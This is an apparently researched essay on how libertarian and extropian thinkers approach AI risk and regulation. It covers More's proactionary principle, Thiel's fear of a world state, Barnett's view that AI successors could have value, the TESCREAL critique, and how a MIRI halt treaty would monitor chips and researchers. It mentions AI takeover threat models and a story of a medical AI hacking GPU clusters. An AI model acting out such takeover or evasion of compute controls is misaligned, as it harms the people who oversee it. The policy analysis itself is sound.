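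*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's habit of extending historical growth trends. It argues that someone predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction would work out the bomb's effects, not look up past rates of economic growth. Hanson also gave causal arguments about how innovations spread, but his estimates of speed rely heavily on the trends.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses. At some point that advice will stop being right, and someone who expects a sudden leap in AI cannot count on noticing when. Hanson was still unworried in June 2023, when George Mason University's *Can We Stop Runaway AI* quoted his view that AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe".

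### The danger of too much caution

More developed his proactionary principle from a 2004 Extropy Institute summit. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. A well-known 1998 version of the precautionary principle recommends precautions against a threatened harm even before scientists have established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More puts that burden on whoever wants to restrict the activity.

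More argued that the precautionary principle assumes the worst about a new technology but assumes that a ban will do no harm, and that it ignores dangers people already live with, such as infection and famine. He wanted decision-makers to treat natural and technological risks alike and to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. If a ban keeps a medicine from being developed, for example, the people it would have cured stay sick, but this harm is hard to see because the medicine never existed. Econlib (2007) praised him for this use of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they make a choice.

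The proactionary principle allows restrictions on an activity only if it threatens a harm that is both severe and reasonably probable, and the restriction must be proportionate to that harm. *The Proactionary Principle* (More 2005), a revised version posted for comment, adds that officials should set a date for reconsidering each decision. More was warier of international bodies, and warned in 2006 that global regulation could impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation and public report cards.

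Some of More's rules favor leaving AI alone and others favor limiting it. He ranks known threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which would make superintelligence a low priority. But he also gives priority to irreversible harms, and he discounts a harm only to the extent that people can adapt to it, which would be impossible after extinction. Someone who accepted both Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger and More's principle could therefore support a ban. The burden of proof matters most to people who are unsure, because they have to decide what to do before they have the evidence.

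More applied his thinking to AI in a 2023 article, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that More seemed to offer only a choice between stopping advanced AI out of fear and hurrying toward its benefits.

On 9 January 2026 More debated Yudkowsky online, together with Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who had also been on the Extropian list, and Natasha Vita-More, who had chaired the 2004 summit. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), More did not claim that the risk was zero. He argued that everyone alive is dying of old age, that AI might prevent this, and that delaying AI therefore also causes deaths. He feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI, and he asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people.

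Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much as an AI with one such goal would. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This explains why having many goals would not make an AI kind, but it does not show that every AI would lack friendly goals. For that, Yudkowsky relied on his belief that nobody understands current AI well enough to choose its goals. In *Human+ AI*, Vita-More accuses him of treating a possibility as inevitable.

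Sandberg defended the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, which stacks several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Over a thousand attacks, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Sandberg admitted that the safeguards would fail eventually. That may be acceptable for computer viruses, where people repair the damage and carry on, but not if a single failure is fatal. He thought AI might lie somewhere between computer viruses and nuclear weapons, which need control from above.

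Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a firmly pro-AI writer, describes the event as a revival of arguments from the old mailing list. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to different predictions rather than different values. He and More both want much longer lives and smarter people, and Yudkowsky has some hope for enhancing human intelligence because people can check whether a smarter human is still friendly.

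Other old allies of More share his worry about central control. In the debate *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, the computer scientist Miller argued for spreading power widely and preserving human institutions as AI develops. Christine Peterson of the 2004 summit moderated the debate.

### Thiel and the world state

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered in 2006 to match $100,000 in donations to MIRI, and by 2013 his foundation had given it more than $1 million. At that time MIRI hoped to build a friendly superintelligence. Both later changed their positions, MIRI at least as much as Thiel. By 2025 MIRI wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Thiel had become one of its best-known opponents.

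Thiel explained his objection to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025 and in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. He does not deny that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI could be catastrophic, but he worries about the usual remedy. Because these dangers cross borders, people who fear them tend to ask for an authority that can act everywhere. He thinks that for AI, this authority would have to control the world's computers and watch what people do with them. A frightened public might welcome it in return for peace and safety, but no rival state could check such a government, and dissidents would have no other country to flee to.

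He puts this in Christian terms. He says the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon, and in the lectures he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. The political argument does not depend on the theology, because an atheist can also believe that fear makes people give up freedoms and that a bad world government would be very hard to remove.

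Thiel is right that a worldwide halt would need an unusual amount of international power. But MIRI proposes a treaty among states that would keep their own armies, courts and borders, and decades of nuclear treaties have not produced a world government. Thiel could answer that AI is harder to control than uranium, so inspectors would need wider powers. How strong his argument is depends on whether those powers would keep growing or governments could confine them to a few kinds of chip.

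Thiel also expects far less from AI than Yudkowsky does. He told Douthat that AI was probably about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. His greater fear is stagnation. He thinks progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, and he sees AI as one of the few ways out. A person with those beliefs would refuse to risk tyranny to stop AI, even without a religious reason.

### Barnett and the value of AI successors

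Barnett studied AI trends at the research group Epoch and later co-founded an AI company, Mechanize. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, while his colleague Ege Erdil expected it to take at least 30. So his opposition to a slowdown does not come from a belief that powerful AI is far away.

Like Hanson, he doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to take over the world. He also expects people to keep some control as AI improves, because it is usually easier to judge an answer than to produce one. People could check an AI slightly smarter than themselves, correct it, and use it to help check the next one. A critic replied that by this reasoning GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. The critic added that in experiments, such chains had helped with chess puzzles but not with judging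 a chatbot's answers.

Barnett's most unusual argument is about what would follow if AI replaced humanity. Many longtermists regard extinction as vastly worse than any delay because it would leave the universe empty. Barnett points out that an AI takeover would leave a civilization of AIs, which might be conscious and live well. He says the death of every human would be a devastating tragedy, but he thinks the loss would be smaller than the longtermist argument assumes. Much of his case against a pause is that it would let living people die before AI could save them.

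One reader replied that speeding up AI by a year would add only about one part in ten billion to the resources a civilization could eventually use, so even a slight preference for a future guided by humans would outweigh the loss from delay. If a civilization of AIs would be worth 99 per cent as much as one guided by humans, a one-year pause that lowered the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save one part in 10,000 of the future's value (0.01 × 0.01), a million times the loss from the delay. Barnett's argument about the far future therefore works only if AIs would, on average, do at least as well as people. He sees no good reason to expect them to do worse, but few people would be confident of that to within one per cent.

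Many other effective altruists who worry about AI share his interest in the welfare of AIs. In one EA Survey, 22 per cent of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds, and 47 per cent disagreed. Among those who made AI risk a top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. Many of the people who want to slow AI down therefore share his premise, but they probably disagree with him about whether an uncontrolled AI would create lives worth having.

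Barnett finds it hard to name any technology that society regulates too little. A critic offered the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous, which even Cochrane wants regulated more strictly.

### Ball's narrow exception

Ball expects superintelligence sooner than many people who want to ban it. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80 to 90 per cent chance of it within 20 years. But he doubts that it would be like a god that can do anything at once, and he worries more about its effects on society. He worries, for example, that an AI company worth $50 trillion could be too powerful for anyone to restrain, and he once defended open models partly to prevent this.

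He gives the fullest account of his politics in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, which he wrote after the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination and taxes to protect jobs. He is skeptical that AI will kill everyone but offers little argument beyond the difficulty of proving a negative, and a reader asked him for his reasons. He wants the state to manage only the risk of catastrophe from human misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants or, before long, biological weapons.

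Part of his case is economic. If a criminal used a model to do $5 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $800 billion, the developer could pay for at most 16 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the company too little reason to be careful. Soares uses the same reasoning about limited liability, but applies it to extinction and argues for a shutdown.

Ball's other main reason is that the state will act regardless of what libertarians want. Once security officials understand what the best models can do, he expects them to try to keep AI for themselves, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He says that most libertarians who share this fear have responded by denying that the risks exist, and that this will delay the state only briefly. He would rather accept a limited role for the state and define it carefully. Private institutions would stand between the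 government and the AI companies, so that officials would have some control over the technology without running it.

He accepts safeguards that can fail. He thinks companies that make DNA to order should screen their customers and the sequences they request, even though a determined criminal could split an order into pieces too short to screen. Intelligence agencies and disease monitoring might then catch what the screening missed. He argued to Wiblin that trying to make misuse impossible would bring massive government intrusion into private life. He would also regulate large AI companies as a whole instead of setting a threshold of computing power for each model, since he expects such thresholds to become outdated.

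In the essay, Ball simply opposed pauses. In July 2026 he went slightly beyond that, calling for a plan in case a slowdown became necessary.

### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about government

| Person | View of the risk | View of the state | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | Usually harmful, but predictable law can work | Worldwide halt, enforced by treaty |
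| Hanson | One AI is very unlikely to outrun the world | Courts and property rights work better than emergency powers | Liability and insurance |
| More | Real but uncertain; aging and stagnation are also deadly | Global control could become authoritarian | Proportionate limits, with the burden of proof on those who propose them |
| Thiel | Possible, but AI is about as important as the early internet | A world state is a danger comparable to catastrophe | No global control of AI |
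| Barnett | Roughly 10 per cent; AI successors could have value | Regulates most technologies too much | No slowdown |
| Ball | Misuse is a serious danger; extinction is doubtful | Necessary, but likely to seize AI | Narrow rules, with private bodies between state and companies |

The third column varies much less than the second. Everyone in the table expects governments to do a great deal of harm, and the only person who wants a worldwide halt is also the only one nearly certain of extinction. The debates fit this pattern. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's beliefs would lead to severe regulation if other people held them, and Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that ordinary politics could handle an AI that did not improve itself rapidly. Both men could see that they would have favored a policy closer to the other's if they had shared his forecast.

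Beliefs about government matter more among people with moderate estimates of the danger, because they can accept only a small chance that regulation leads to dystopia. Barnett and Scott Alexander give fairly close estimates of the risk, roughly 10 and 20 per cent, but Alexander supports international regulation of chips and Barnett opposes a slowdown. Alexander expects such rules to do little harm and stay limited, while Barnett expects regulation to go too far and considers delay very harmful.

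Ball and Thiel both fear that the state will use AI's dangers to justify taking control of the technology, but they differ, mainly about how governments behave. Thiel resists the demand for safety because he thinks it leads toward a world state. Ball thinks that officials will step in anyway, and that if libertarians refuse to help write the rules, people who want a more powerful state will write them.

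## The charge that libertarian habits delayed political action

Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in 2023, twenty years after Hibbard had urged him to work through elected government. Some members of his community think they lost much of that time because they distrusted the state. Two critics outside the community, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think its ideas, including those it inherited from the Extropians, helped start the race to build AGI.

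### An inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett opposes slowing AI down, but he also thinks the community badly misjudged governments. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) noted that stories about AI disaster often rely on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Governments in these stories do almost nothing, so everything depends on a few researchers. In a story Marius Hobbhahn published in 2022, a medical AI hacks a large cluster of GPUs and tries to recruit strangers for an unspecified experiment. The public forgets such incidents as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that people understand oil spills and would be much more frightened by harm from a strange technology that grows more powerful every year.

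By November 2023 Barnett thought events had proved Schubert right. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain was hosting a summit on the subject, and Congress had held a hearing, even though AI had done little harm. Judging by the timing, Barnett attributed this response to impressive new language models rather than to any campaign by effective altruists. That probably understates what campaigners did, because AI-safety groups organized two of the other events on his list, the letter calling for a pause and the statement about extinction. But ChatGPT surely gave them a much larger audience.

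Barnett expected more regulation whatever the community did. He estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about hasty rules, citing a 1998 copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks even when the copying was legal. Some critics think the law discouraged research on cryptography.

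The day after Barnett posted the essay, a commenter called JWS blamed the mistake on San Francisco Bay Area libertarians, who assumed that government "doesn't know what it's doing and won't do anything". JWS later admitted that this was too broad a stereotype. Barnett replied that he broadly shared those biases but had still expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology, though not necessarily well.

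His reply exposes a gap in JWS's explanation. Free-market economists mainly complain that governments do too much after a scare, so a low opinion of officials is no reason to expect inaction. Hanson expected severe regulation if most people came to share Yudkowsky's fears.

Yudkowsky's forecast of a hard takeoff explains the assumption better. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he pictured a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement" until its AI could reprogram itself and outpace everyone else. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone would know it was time to act and could say so without looking foolish. If AI does nothing alarming until the final weeks, even an excellent government would see no reason to act before then.

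Distrust of the state could still have discouraged members from lobbying. Someone who expects politicians to pass a bad law has little reason to spend ten years lobbying them, even if some law is certain to pass.

### Reasons for staying out of politics

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, warned about this neglect before ChatGPT, in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling* (2021). He wrote that he found LessWrong's readers harder to interest than other morally concerned AI researchers in what happens when many AIs serve many competing owners. He granted that "Politics is the Mind-Killer" had not told anyone to ignore politics, but he thought readers who doubted their own self-control might avoid the subject to be safe. Others, he wrote, feared manipulation so much that they came to despise people who were good at using power.

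Paul Christiano disagreed. He guessed that fewer than 2 per cent of the papers at a leading AI conference in 2020 dealt with several AIs interacting, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of the community's work. He also thought rationalists and effective altruists were nearly as interested in governing AI as in aligning it. Critch answered that the community should be compared with skilled political operators rather than the average AI researcher, because those operators would shape the future and thought about power better than the community did.

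Christiano's figures are rough guesses, but they make it hard to believe that the community forgot about government. It studied the subject more than it lobbied. Christiano avoided arguments about who should hold power and preferred work that would benefit everyone. Members' study of government also had gaps. A reader who searched LessWrong for "confidence-building measures" (steps that rival states take to reassure each other) found five mentions, two of which the reader had written.

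In a comment on Tabarrok's 2024 essay, Orpheus16 wrote that they had often seen people discourage colleagues from talking to policymakers, on the grounds that everyone who worried about existential risk belonged to one camp and should stay together. Orpheus16 then imagined a community that had grown up among national-security officials instead of Bay Area libertarians. Its members would assume that government should decide what happens with AI, and anyone who wanted to tell venture capitalists about it would have to justify doing so.

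Orpheus16's example shows, as intended, how much the starting point affected which proposals seemed extreme, but it does not show that the other community would have done better. Security officials might have asked for licences and emergency plans, both of which Orpheus16 favours, but they might also have treated superintelligence as a weapon and tried to build it first. The pressure Orpheus16 describes may not have come from libertarianism. People may not have wanted to fall out with their friends at the AI companies, a worry Scott Alexander raised in 2022.

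Similar habits persist where libertarians are few. *The bottleneck is political will not research* counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety. It attributes this to the higher status of research and to funders who consider it wasteful to repeat a message, although repetition is how most people become convinced. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, blames a concern for respectability. Alfour devised a campaign for the group ControlAI and found that most policymakers had never heard of the risk of extinction, while policy organizations acted as if policymakers already knew of it and needed careful persuasion. Effective altruists, who mostly lean left, supply much of the field's staff and money, so libertarian views can hardly explain all of these habits.

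### *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*

In April 2026, soon after Yudkowsky argued that only law could prevent extinction, another LessWrong user, Kuperman (2026), argued in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that such a law would need a political movement behind it. Kuperman complained that many people on the site still considered elections pointless or even harmful, and asked them how else they expected to get rules as strict as Yudkowsky's. Kuperman believed many of them hoped that enough politicians would recognize the danger on their own, perhaps after a shocking display of what AI could do.

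Kuperman thought this unlikely, because Congress often ignores even popular policies when no member's seat depends on them. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still forbids it. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it, but it is still in force. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, yet the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban its chrysotile form until 2024. AI also has a rich lobby, which Kuperman expected to spend heavily on elections whether or not its opponents did.

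The essay ended by promoting a presidential campaign for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruism. A commenter compared two hypothetical plans. One had a 10 per cent chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins to accept a treaty, and the other had a 1 per cent chance of electing somebody who already wants one. The first is better if the movement can pursue only one. Kuperman replied that the movement could do both, and that other politicians would not listen until a campaign had shown them that voters cared. If so, a losing campaign could be worthwhile, but Kuperman did not estimate how many politicians it would persuade.

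Another commenter wondered whom Kuperman was arguing against, since members had already raised money for candidates and several organizations were lobbying full time. By 2026 the complaint no longer described the whole community, though Kuperman had met people with that attitude in person.

Barnett and Kuperman may both be right about governments, though they seem to contradict each other, because they rely on different kinds of evidence. Barnett points to an executive order, a summit and a hearing, which leaders can arrange in months without giving up much. Kuperman points to laws that Congress has to pass against opposition. Governments may well notice a danger quickly but legislate slowly. If so, staying out of politics did little harm to the goals of people who want modest precautions, but much more to the goals of those who want a halt.

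### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres published their critique in the journal First Monday in 2024. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humanity, and Cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, explains that Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics.

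Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that all seven movements share its ancestry and many of the same people. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres uses Nick Bostrom as the example. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres also accuse the movements of keeping eugenic attitudes, citing the movements' preoccupation with IQ and some members' support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist.

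The part of the argument most relevant to AI policy is that these ideas help AI companies. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres says believers think they need AGI to reach utopia, so they want to build it as fast as possible while keeping control of it. On this account, Yudkowsky and the people who want to speed up AI hope for the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres argues that warnings about extinction let a company present AGI as a safety problem and call itself a safety organization while it releases harmful products and gathers power.

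The history supports some of this. MIRI was founded to bring about the Singularity, and Thiel funded it at the time. Gebru says Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the literature on AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. People who feared superintelligence therefore helped create at least two of the companies now trying to build it.

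A shared origin does not show that the fear is mistaken. Turing and Wiener worried about machines taking control decades before the first issue of *Extropy*, and whether they were right depends on how such machines would behave. The shared origin is a reason to check whether members accepted one another's assumptions too easily, but it does not establish that they did.

The critique is also less about libertarianism than its attention to the Extropians might suggest. Surveys of LessWrong and effective altruism find that libertarians are a minority in both, and a small one among effective altruists. This counts against treating the whole bundle as libertarian, but it does not answer the charge about eugenics, because eugenics had many supporters on the left. Julian Huxley, the liberal internationalist who promoted transhumanism, was a prominent eugenicist.

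In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan says the concept helps show outsiders what Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen have in common. Both think that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread through space, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan complains that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, also warns that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds every view it describes.

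Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Whatever people think of future generations, they will worry more about AI than about climate change if they expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years, and less if they don't. The two sides are also closer on policy than their language suggests. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt, which would end the AGI companies' main project, and Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce that moratorium without the threat of military force that Torres criticizes Yudkowsky for.

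So the charge of serving the builders fits the people who founded and funded AI companies much better than it fits those who now want to close them. Gebru and Torres also have an objection to AGI that does not depend on its supporters' intellectual links to eugenics, and that a libertarian could find persuasive. They argue that engineers test a product by deciding what it should and should not do, and cannot do that for a system meant to do everything. They would have engineers build AI for defined purposes instead.

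### What earlier political work could have achieved

Before 2022, a campaign for strict limits on AI would very probably have failed. Gebru recalls that when Elon Musk compared AI to summoning the devil, many people in the field laughed at him. A senator who asked them for advice would have heard that superintelligence was science fiction, and could not have tried a chatbot that gave reason to doubt it.

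Preparation was a more realistic goal. Advocates could have drafted bills, worked out how to track chips, and placed people who understood the subject in legislators' offices. This work would have been most valuable in 2023, when politicians suddenly wanted explanations. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians now have much less use for a neutral expert because many already have opinions. Advocates now need allies and political capital, which take longer to acquire.

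Earlier publicity could also have done harm. If books about the danger of superintelligence helped persuade Altman to found a company, speeches about it might have persuaded a government to start a weapons programme. Ngo lists a massive acceleration of AI among the harms a safety movement might cause. He still thinks effective altruists focus too little on the next twenty years of politics compared with the distant future.

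Historians could test how much the delay mattered by tracing the sources of the rules that governments adopted from 2023 onward. If officials took the main provisions from papers that governance researchers had written years before, the early work was useful and more of it might have achieved more. Historians could also interview legislators, some of whom heard about extinction risk before ChatGPT. If those legislators later voted no differently from similar colleagues who had not, Barnett is probably right that people changed their minds mostly because of the technology itself.

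Old emails and grant applications would be the best evidence of whether libertarian habits caused the delay. They could show whether libertarians turned down political work more often than left-leaning members who expected an equally sudden takeoff. If both groups turned it down at about the same rate, the expectation of a sudden takeoff was more to blame than libertarian politics.

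## Whether AI limits can be enforced without mass surveillance

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) blamed a "strong libertarian bias" for the reluctance of people who study catastrophic risks to take global governance seriously. An earlier speaker had called the risks of government severe, and Hughes replied that anarchy has risks too. Libertarians who accept the danger of AI worry about both. How much power governments would need to limit AI depends on how many computers officials have to find and whether researchers learn to manage with fewer.

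### Caplan and Bostrom

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, set out the libertarian worry most fully in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century softened or collapsed because leaders such as Stalin and Mao died and less committed people replaced them. Poverty was not the reason, since both men were secure in power while millions of their subjects starved. Caplan thinks the successors had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this from its elite by cutting off contact with the outside world, but then it would learn nothing from its rivals and eventually fall far enough behind for them to overthrow it.

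A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbors to be compared with and no rivals to fall behind. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that one will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

Caplan thought fear of catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world government. For example, countries might tire of negotiating one environmental treaty at a time, set up a global agency and force holdouts to join. Because environmental rules affect the whole economy, the agency would end up doing much of what national governments used to do. An AI agency could expand its powers in the same way. Caplan conceded that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he thought most alarms of this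 kind had turned out exaggerated.

By Caplan's numbers, each percentage point that an AI treaty adds to the chance of a single world government adds about a quarter of a point to the chance of lasting tyranny. If lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, a treaty that cut the risk of extinction by one point would be worthwhile unless it made a single world government more likely by about four points or more. Caplan suspected that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would lower that limit.

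Caplan also doubted there was much extinction risk to remove. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky, he sided with Hanson on whether an AI could suddenly leap ahead. He expected many governments to build dangerous AIs on purpose, but found this no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist.

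Surveillance plays a small part in Caplan's chapter. He thought better cameras would help a regime catch dissidents, but the Soviet Union had kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand of them a year. Cameras also would not reveal a senior official who had privately stopped believing in the regime. By this reasoning, datacenter inspectors are less dangerous than the single authority that might emerge to direct them.

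Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, addressed the same trade-off from the other side in 2019 with his "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use it, the threat of punishment would not be enough to protect cities, and the police would have to stop every bomber in advance.

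Bostrom then described what this might take. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could speak to the wearer or send a drone. He estimated that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, running it worldwide would take less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

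*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* calls Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis a "wet blanket" on political liberty and technological progress, because a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh large benefits from both. But Bostrom did not recommend the surveillance tags he described. A comment on the essay points out that critics often misread him, and that he thought mass surveillance would be necessary only if a technology such as an easily made pandemic virus emerged. He considered the argument for surveillance only as strong as the evidence that the world is vulnerable, and he left open whether the dangers of surveillance outweigh its benefits.

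Bostrom's argument also depends on how many people could cause the disaster. Constant monitoring of individuals is most useful when any one of them could cause it. If only a few states and large organizations could, watching ordinary citizens would achieve little, and the states would mainly need a way to hold one another to an agreement. If a superintelligence takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, only states and large companies can build one. If anyone could build one on a home computer, the danger would resemble that of the bomb made of glass and metal.

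### Whom MIRI's agreement would affect

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out in detail how governments might enforce a halt. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require inspectors' approval for any run above 10^22. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the higher limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same limits.

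The table arranges the main measures from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | People affected | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by large datacenters | Companies and governments that run them | In a staged version, sites with over 100,000 chips, then over 10,000 |
| Chip registration | Owners, makers and sellers of AI chips | Clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| Inspection | Operators and customers of registered sites | Continuous checks on how the chips are used |
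| Research limits | Researchers, teachers, publishers and funders | Work on more capable general AI, or on more efficient AI and chips |
| Monitoring of individuals | Present and former AI researchers | Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people |

Reporting by the largest datacenters would hardly affect people's private lives. MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, and the companies that own the sites could keep them.

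Registration would also cover smaller clusters, as long as they exceed the equivalent of sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities, and would then update a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers every 90 days. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice and approval from a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. Even broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

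This rule would be hard to enforce against the smallest clusters it covers. MIRI's team is unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Two eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so officials could not identify them from an electricity bill. They would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and ordinary police work. Those methods can lead them to innocent buyers, such as a film studio that uses the same chips to render images.

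Inspectors would also check what registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Before a training run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer would have to give officials supervised access to all its code and data, which might include medical or banking records. One American and one Chinese inspector would then have to approve the run in person. Any member country could ask for a short-notice inspection of a covered facility, though the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

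Some American industries already have permanent inspectors. Slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a federal inspector is present, and every commercial nuclear plant has two resident inspectors. Neither arrangement has led to tyranny. A libertarian may be more troubled that military and intelligence datacenters could get less strict inspections than private ones, since governments are the owners Caplan worried about most.

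### Limits on research and researchers

The research rules restrict speech as well as ownership. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, including work on methods that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for advanced AI. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. MIRI's team calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and says it would have preferred to avoid them.

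One precedent for limits on AI is the American rules that treated cryptography as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996. Many libertarians regard those rules as a warning. The digital money that interested some Extropians depended on strong cryptography, and the restrictions did not stop people in other countries from learning the mathematics.

American and Chinese officials could check that the research had stopped by interviewing people who used to do it, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors inside organizations that might resume it. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews. Penalties might have to be severe, and a footnote suggests that countries could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build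 a superintelligence. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove intent, and a student who broke the limits through carelessness could face the same charge as someone who conspired to break them.

Whether enforcing AI limits amounts to mass surveillance depends on how many people officials monitor. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Monitoring all 70,000 would affect about one person in 117,000 worldwide. Including everyone at the main chip companies would bring the total to about a million, and including anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI might bring it to tens of millions. The agreement targets the smaller groups, whose members would face far more scrutiny than people in almost any other profession.

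### When fewer chips are enough

A cap on computing power weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency doubles every eight months, it rises 64-fold in four years. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. After four years at that rate, about 450 chips could achieve the same result in the same time.

MIRI's team uses a slightly faster rate, citing a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The study estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. The table also includes a hypothetical tenfold rate, because AI that helps with research could speed up progress.

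| Improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after four years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every eight months | 450 | 7.2 years |
| Threefold each year | 360 | 6.8 years |
| Tenfold each year | 3 | 3.3 years |

These figures leave out improvements in chips, which would shorten the times. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction on its own. Another invention like it would immediately cut the number of chips needed from 29,000 to about 4,000, perhaps before inspectors knew about it.

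The main reason for the research rules is that if AI methods kept improving, officials would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. MIRI's team doubts such monitoring is possible and says it is "certainly not morally desirable". It would rather monitor thousands of researchers now than everybody's computers later. A libertarian who wants AI limits but rejects the research rules should therefore expect a chip cap either to become useless or to require much more intrusion into private life.

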